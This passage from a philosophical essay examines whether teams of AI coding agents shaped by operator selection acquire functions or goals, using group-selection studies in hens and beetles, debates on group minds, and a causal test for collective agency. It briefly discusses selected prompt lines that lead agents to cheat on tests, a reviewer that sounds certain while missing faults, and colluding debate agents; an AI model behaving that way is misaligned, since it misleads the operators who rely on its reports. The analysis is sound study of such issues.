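The blind version belongs in the first row, and so does the intended version if the operator would have kept any line that raised the score from 41 to 47. The operator needed their knowledge to write the line, but it made no difference to whether they kept it. Selection can therefore occur even when operators know what they are doing. If the operator would have dropped the line on its score alone but kept it because the logs showed the coder's restraint, the case belongs in the second row.

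Because scores are noisy, the first question seldom has a definite answer for a single line. The next table shows how often an operator would keep the line if it raised the success rate from 41% to 47%, and how often if it had no effect. The last column is the share of cases in which the operator kept the helpful line but would have dropped it if it had no effect. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, and that whenever an operator would keep a useless line by chance, they would also keep a helpful one.

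| Test and rule | Keeps the helpful line | Keeps a useless line | Kept only because of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, any gain | 78% | 47% | 40% |
| 400 tasks, any gain | 95% | 49% | 49% |
| 400 tasks, gain of at least 3 points | 81% | 20% | 75% |

With the first rule, the operator would have kept the line anyway in 60% of the cases where it survived. A larger test helps only a little, because a useless line still beats the old version about half the time. Requiring a clear gain helps much more, but the operator then discards the helpful line in about one case in five. So how much a line's effect explains its survival depends partly on how the operator runs the test.

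The second question is easier to answer by experiment than by asking the operator, who may not remember what the decision was based on. In such an experiment, another person could choose which version to keep after seeing only the two scores. In search programs such as GRAFT, the answer is known because a fixed rule keeps the highest-scoring scaffolds. Showing the rewriting model examples of past runs changed which scaffolds it wrote, but the rule for keeping them stayed the same.

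## Whether the function belongs to the team, its members or the operator

The selection theories imply that protecting working code is a function even in the blind version of the coding example. If so, the function could belong to the reviewer, the coder, the whole team or the operator.

### The unit of selection

A unit of selection is the thing whose variants compete to be kept. In a scaffold it could be a single prompt, a role or the whole team, and the choice of unit can change which variant wins. Suppose an operator has an old and a new version of both the planner and the reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks the team solves with each combination.

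| | Old reviewer | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 40 | 39 |
| New planner | 38 | 52 |

The new planner alone costs the team two points, and the new reviewer alone costs it one. If these effects simply added up, the team with both would score 37. It scores 52, so the interaction between the two changes is

52 − 38 − 39 + 40 = 15 points.

This could happen if the new planner ends each step with a condition that the finished code must meet, and the new reviewer checks only those conditions. If only the planner is replaced, the conditions are just more text for the coder to read, and if only the reviewer is replaced, it has nothing to check.

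An operator who tests one role at a time will reject both changes and stay at 40. Only an operator who compares whole teams will find and keep the new pair, which makes the pair the unit of selection. Tying the review to the plan is a function of the pair, because neither prompt can do it alone. Each prompt still has a function within the pair, just as a key's function is to open a lock, though it is useless without one.

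Selection of single roles could also favour the new versions if suitable partners were already common. Suppose many teams draw their planners and reviewers at random from a shared pool. The new planner scores 13 points more than the old one when paired with a new reviewer and two points less with an old reviewer, so it does better on average once more than 2/15 of the reviewers, or about 13%, are new. The new reviewer does better once more than 1/15 of the planners, or about 7%, are new. If new reviewers and new planners are both rarer than this, selection works against both.

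Some search programs can get around this problem. GRAFT keeps five scaffolds at a time, so the variants scoring 38 and 39 might survive long enough for the rewriting model to combine them. ADIAS can change up to three components in one round, so it can replace both prompts at once.

The interaction is also harder to measure than a single score. With 100 tasks for each combination, each score has a standard error of about five points, but the interaction has one of about ten because it combines four scores. A 15-point interaction would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero with 100 tasks per combination and about three with 400.

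### Hens selected by the cage

Scoring each role separately can also mislead an operator. If the operator graded the reviewer on how many real faults it found, the three-fault limit would look harmful, because its benefit appears only in the coder's work.

Livestock breeders have the same difficulty with animals that share a cage. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* distinguishes direct effects, which an animal's genes have on its own performance, from associative effects, which one animal has on another. Suppose a hen in a cage of nine lays 20 more eggs than average but pecks her eight cage mates so badly that each lays five fewer. A breeder who ranks hens by their own egg counts will choose her, even though she lowers the cage's total by 20 eggs.

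The experiment in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) avoided this by selecting whole cages. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed the daughters of each father in a shared cage and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

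Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Their daily laying rate also rose, from 52% to 68%, but hens surviving 348 days at the old rate would still have laid about 181 eggs each. The speed of the change surprised Muir most, since most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation.

*The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* reports mortality of 22–37% in crossbred hens with intact beaks and 2–3% in the same crosses with trimmed beaks, which suggests that cannibalism caused many of the deaths. It also cites findings that the genes of a hen's group mates account for 33–76% of the heritable variation in how long she survives. A breeder who judges each hen only on her own merits overlooks this part of the variation.

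Muir's control hens lived alone, so they can't show how much mortality in shared cages would have fallen without selection. A companion paper of the same name, by Craig and Muir (1996), partly fills this gap by comparing hens from the selected line, the unselected line and a commercial strain in 12-hen cages. The selected hens behaved least aggressively. But in staged contests between pairs of birds, selected and unselected hens did not differ, and selected males were more aggressive than unselected ones. So selection seems to have changed how hens behaved in their home cages without making the line gentler in general. Similarly, if a team's members work well together on one benchmark, that doesn't show an operator that the team is cooperative in general.

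Muir's groups were also families, so a hen's cage mates shared many of her genes. Selection between groups can work without such relatedness. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments in which Michael Wade formed groups of flour beetles at random and selected the groups for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups worked in both directions, whereas selecting individuals did not.

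*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which researchers selected two lines of Japanese quail for weight at six weeks while restricting their food. The line selected on both direct and associative (social) effects gained about 0.5 grams per hatch, while the line selected on direct effects alone gained nothing and its mortality rose. The weight gain and the rise in deaths were each only about two standard errors from zero, but a later experiment on the same population confirmed the results.

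Muir intended to breed hens that would live longer in shared cages, but he could select for survival without knowing which behaviours were killing them. Although he scored whole cages, the trait that spread seems to belong to individual hens, because each hen inherits her own tendency to peck or not. Similarly, when an operator scores a whole team, the resulting function may still belong to one line in one member's prompt.

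### Functions and goals

A heart has the function of pumping blood without having that as a goal, and the same could be true of a team of agents and its function. A selected function depends on the past, whereas a goal depends on whether the system would tend to do something else if its usual behaviour no longer led to the goal.

Suppose the test tasks change so that the team must replace old code even where it works. If the three-fault limit still restrains the coder, the team will keep leaving working code alone, as selection favoured, and its score will fall. The operator will probably notice and rewrite the prompt. A high score is therefore the operator's goal, even though the line has a function the operator never thought of.

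The coder may well have goals of its own in some sense. A capable model might identify what the new tasks require and ignore the reviewer's short list. This would be evidence about the coder, but would not by itself show that the team had a goal. A newly assembled team might also pursue a goal flexibly and yet have no selected function, because it has not yet undergone selection.

### When a group has a mind of its own

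Philosophers who discuss whether groups have minds have mostly considered companies and research teams. Bryce Huebner's book *Macrocognition* (2014) is one of the more cautious defences of the idea that they do. In a review also titled *Macrocognition*, Tollefsen sets out three principles from the book and remarks that they are really prohibitions.

The first rules out a collective mind when the group's behaviour results from how a few powerful or intelligent people organised it to achieve their own goals. The other members are then tools, and information "trickles down" to them from those in charge. Any representations (internal states that stand for things) the system produces are for those in charge, not the group.

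The second principle rules out a collective mind when "collective behavior bubbles up from simple rules" that individuals follow. Termites build elaborate nests this way. The rules each termite follows and the way the termites' actions combine explain the nest, so there is no need to suppose that the colony represents it.

Wringe's *Macrocognition*, another review of the book, discusses how Huebner applies these principles to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Carol Rovane had attributed group agency to the project because scientists at the Oak Ridge laboratory often deliberated from the point of view of the whole project. Huebner disagrees because he thinks the organisation served J. Robert Oppenheimer's goals.

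A team of AI agents looks like an even clearer case than Oak Ridge. The operator created every role to get programming tasks solved and can delete any of them. But in the blind version, the operator never intended the coder's restraint, and nobody told the coder to leave working code alone. Whether the first principle still applies depends on how one reads it. As Tollefsen quotes it, the principle concerns the organisation's purpose and doesn't require the people in charge to intend each resulting behaviour, so on that reading it covers the blind version. It fits less well if its main point is that the people at the top supply the information and use the results.

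The second principle would probably rule out a collective mind anyway. The coder's restraint follows from a simple rule, "List at most three faults", and from how the model responds to short lists. A language model is much more complicated than a termite, but this explanation doesn't require the team to represent working code as worth protecting.

Huebner's third principle applies when a group's members already have the same kind of capacity as the group, and the group's computations are no more sophisticated than theirs. He uses it against the writer James Surowiecki's claim that the stock market judged Morton Thiokol responsible for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Surowiecki's evidence was that shares in four contractors fell after the explosion, but only Morton Thiokol's kept falling sharply through the day. Huebner replies that the judgements of individual traders explain the fall.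 The principle poses a difficulty for teams in which one model plays every role, since any member might be able to do the whole job.

According to Tollefsen, Huebner thinks a group can have a mind if its parts each solve a particular kind of problem and local connections combine their results. The parts also need a "trading-language" in which they can build complex representations without knowing how the others work. The group must also pursue goals flexibly, so that people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The new planner's conditions, which the new reviewer knows how to check, are a little like a trading language. But Huebner expects few groups to meet the full standard, and mentions large high-energy physics teams as possible examples.

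Wringe objects that explanation isn't the only reason for attributing a mind. Somebody who has to deal with Oak Ridge may sensibly treat it as an agent, even if its organisation around Oppenheimer's goals explains what it does. A customer might treat a coding team as one agent for the same practical reason. But we would learn little from the customer's attitude about what the three-fault limit is for, because functions don't require minds. Huebner's principles therefore leave open whether the team, or part of it, has a selected function.

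### Rupert's economy argument

Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, objects to group minds more generally. Suppose Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires Sally. The hiring committee's members voted for her, and somebody sent her a letter. These people's thoughts and actions seem to explain everything that happened, so adding an intention that belongs to Microsoft itself is unnecessary.

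His argument has two premises.

1. If nobody can establish that group cognitive states do distinctive explanatory work, and there is no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.
2. Nobody has established this, and there is no such independent reason.

Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis reply that the argument would also eliminate individuals' cognitive states, because neurons can in principle explain everything a person does, which would make the person's beliefs unnecessary too. In *Distributing cognition*, Huebner (2008) similarly argues that representations in an individual mind often depend on representations in its subsystems, and that collective representations can arise in the same way.

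Rupert gives two answers. First, we have independent evidence of individual cognitive states. Each of us seems to know from experience that we have some, and we successfully predict other people's behaviour by attributing such states to them. Second, his argument removes redundant items within psychology, whereas the neural argument would remove psychology altogether. Psychology describes patterns in behaviour that have no natural description in neuroscience, but group beliefs would add psychological states to cases that individual psychology already explains.

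The second answer is stronger because it explains why successful prediction is weaker evidence of beliefs in groups than in individuals. Rupert needs that explanation if prediction counts as independent evidence for individuals, because Huebner points out that attributing beliefs to a company such as Hewlett-Packard also predicts its behaviour fairly reliably. Huebner agrees that this can't prove companies literally have beliefs.

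Rupert also considers groups of foraging animals. If one site has 80% of the food and another has 20%, about 80% of the animals go to the first. An individual great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found, so the visits of a hundred such birds will add up to the group's pattern, even though the group itself seems to have solved a problem.

The case of the planner and reviewer differs in that the team scores 52, while adding up the separate effects of the new prompts predicts only 37. But explaining this doesn't require a group mind with its own beliefs or desires either. The team scores higher because the planner wrote conditions, the reviewer read them and the coder received better advice.

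Rupert says he has not tried to show that *noncognitive* group states have no causal effects. A team's division into roles is such a state, so he could accept that an operator keeps a team because of how its roles fit together, and that this arrangement has a selected function. He also thinks whether groups have cognitive states is an empirical question that future evidence could settle differently.

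### A causal test for collective agency

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that no individual system has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, they propose a formal test that treats a group as an agent if a model containing a single rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone intervenes in the situation.

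The test has four steps.

1. Build a detailed causal model of the members. It includes each member's policy, meaning the rule by which it acts, and how that policy depends on the rest of the situation.
2. Build a simpler model in which one agent takes the group's place.
3. Specify how outcomes and interventions in the detailed model translate into the simpler one.
4. Check that the two models still agree after every intervention that has a translation.

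In simplified notation, the fourth step requires

Pr(τ(V) after y) = Pr(V\* after ω(y)).

Here y is an intervention in the detailed model, such as a change in what earns a reward, and ω(y) is its translation into the simpler model. V and V\* are the outcomes in the detailed and simpler models, and τ translates V into the terms of the simpler model.

Jørgensen and colleagues count something as an agent if its policy is always a rational way to maximise some utility, a number for how good an outcome is for it. This condition is too easy to meet, because any behaviour is rational for something that values every outcome equally. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if a change elsewhere in the situation would change how it responds to what it observes.

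Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a common design in reinforcement learning. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only at accuracy and the actor only at high predictions, but they prove that a single agent maximising the actual reward is a valid model of the two together, so the pair has a goal that neither member has.

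They also simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels. They modelled each country as an agent and predicted what would happen when the citizens' preferences changed. When the median vote decided, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than for a baseline that ignored the changes, but when a random citizen decided for each country, it was 9.3% higher. So how a group makes decisions affects whether it is useful to model it as one agent.

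#### Teams with fixed prompts

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if its members' policies stay fixed whatever changes elsewhere. The proof assumes that every intervention in the simpler model has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the translation between the models never merges different inputs to the group's decision.

The blind operator's team seems to meet the main condition while it is in use. Each agent reacts to the messages it receives, but the prompts and the model stay the same, so it always reacts by the same rule. If the operator secretly began scoring something else, the agents would behave the same way. If the other assumptions hold too, the team isn't a non-trivial agent.

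The result could change if the model includes the operator. When the score rewards something new, the operator keeps different prompts, and the agents' policies change. The whole loop is therefore a better candidate than the team for an agent that pursues the score. This is unsurprising in a manual loop, since the operator already has that goal, but it is more interesting in an automated search, where people might play no part after choosing the score and the selection rule.

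The boundary between a policy and its inputs isn't always obvious. If the agents can read the scoring rule, a researcher could treat a new rule as a new input to the same policy or as a change to the policy. The verdict may depend on that choice.

#### Two agents that want the same thing

Another of their examples has the same structure as the planner and reviewer. Two agents share a payoff of 2 if both choose option 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they choose differently. If each agent makes its best response to the other's choice, both matching pairs are stable. A single agent choosing for both would always take the payoff of 2, so the two are not a collective agent by this test, even though their payoffs are identical. They become one if each correctly assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt.

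In the planner and reviewer's table, the teams scoring 40 and 52 are both stable in this sense, because changing either role alone lowers the score. A search that changes one role at a time can stay at 40, like the two agents stuck on the lower payoff. A search that compares all four teams will choose the team scoring 52, as a single agent in charge of both roles would. So the unit of selection can affect whether the search behaves like one agent.

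#### Whether history matters

Jørgensen and colleagues say their framework applies however agents reached a stable set of policies. Two teams that would respond the same way to every intervention get the same verdict, even if a designer planned one and a blind search produced the other. The intended, recognised and blind versions of the coding team have identical prompts, so they get the same verdict when the model leaves out the operator.

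Unlike goals, selected functions depend on history, so the same line has such a function only if it has the right history. The causal test can therefore be used to look for a team's goals but can't establish its functions. History can still be useful evidence about goals, since a search that rewards flexible pursuit of a high score may be more likely to produce teams that pursue that score.

So far, Jørgensen and colleagues have applied the test to mathematical examples and simulated voters. They suggest researchers could use it on teams of language models, for instance to check whether two agents meant to argue against each other are colluding. They don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency.

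### Who benefits

Elster's conditions require an effect to benefit some group, which in the coding example is the operator. The function doesn't have to belong to the operator just because the operator benefits. Producing milk is a function of a cow's udder, even when a farmer benefits from the milk. The table separates what has the function from who benefits, assuming that a history of selection is enough for a function.

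| Case | What the selector compared | What has the function | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-fault limit, blind version | Two teams that differed by one line | The line, through its effect on the coder | The operator |
| New planner and reviewer | Teams with different pairs of prompts | The pair, with a part for each prompt | The operator |
| Muir's hens | Families in shared cages | Each hen's restraint towards her cage mates | The farmer and the hens |
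| Bird and Layzell's radio circuit | Whole circuits | The circuit's parts that picked up radio waves | Nobody, if the researchers only wanted an oscillator |

The hens benefit in an ordinary sense, because most of them no longer die early. It is less clear what could be good for a team of agents. If the operator keeps the team's scaffold, it gets copied, and biologists sometimes say that a gene benefits from being copied. In that sense, every selected line in a prompt benefits, including one that leads the agents to cheat on the test. But this only means that there will be more copies of the line, not that the copies are good for the line or the team.

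A function can also harm the operator. Suppose the operator reads the reviewer's reports and keeps whichever version of the reviewer seems most convincing. A line that makes the reviewer sound certain might survive for that reason, even if the reviewer then misses more faults. The line's selected function is then to make the reviewer sound certain, which harms the operator who selected it. The team still doesn't benefit, unless it has some goal that the operator's approval serves.

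Researchers could look for such a goal by changing what wins approval, for example by telling the agents that confident reports now lose marks, while leaving the prompts and the model as they are. If the reviewer still sounds certain until the operator rewrites its prompt, the experiment provides no evidence that the team was seeking approval. If the agents do adapt, each might be seeking approval separately. Their changes would be evidence of a goal of the team's own only if they fit together as if one agent were choosing them all, including changes that help only when two roles make them together.
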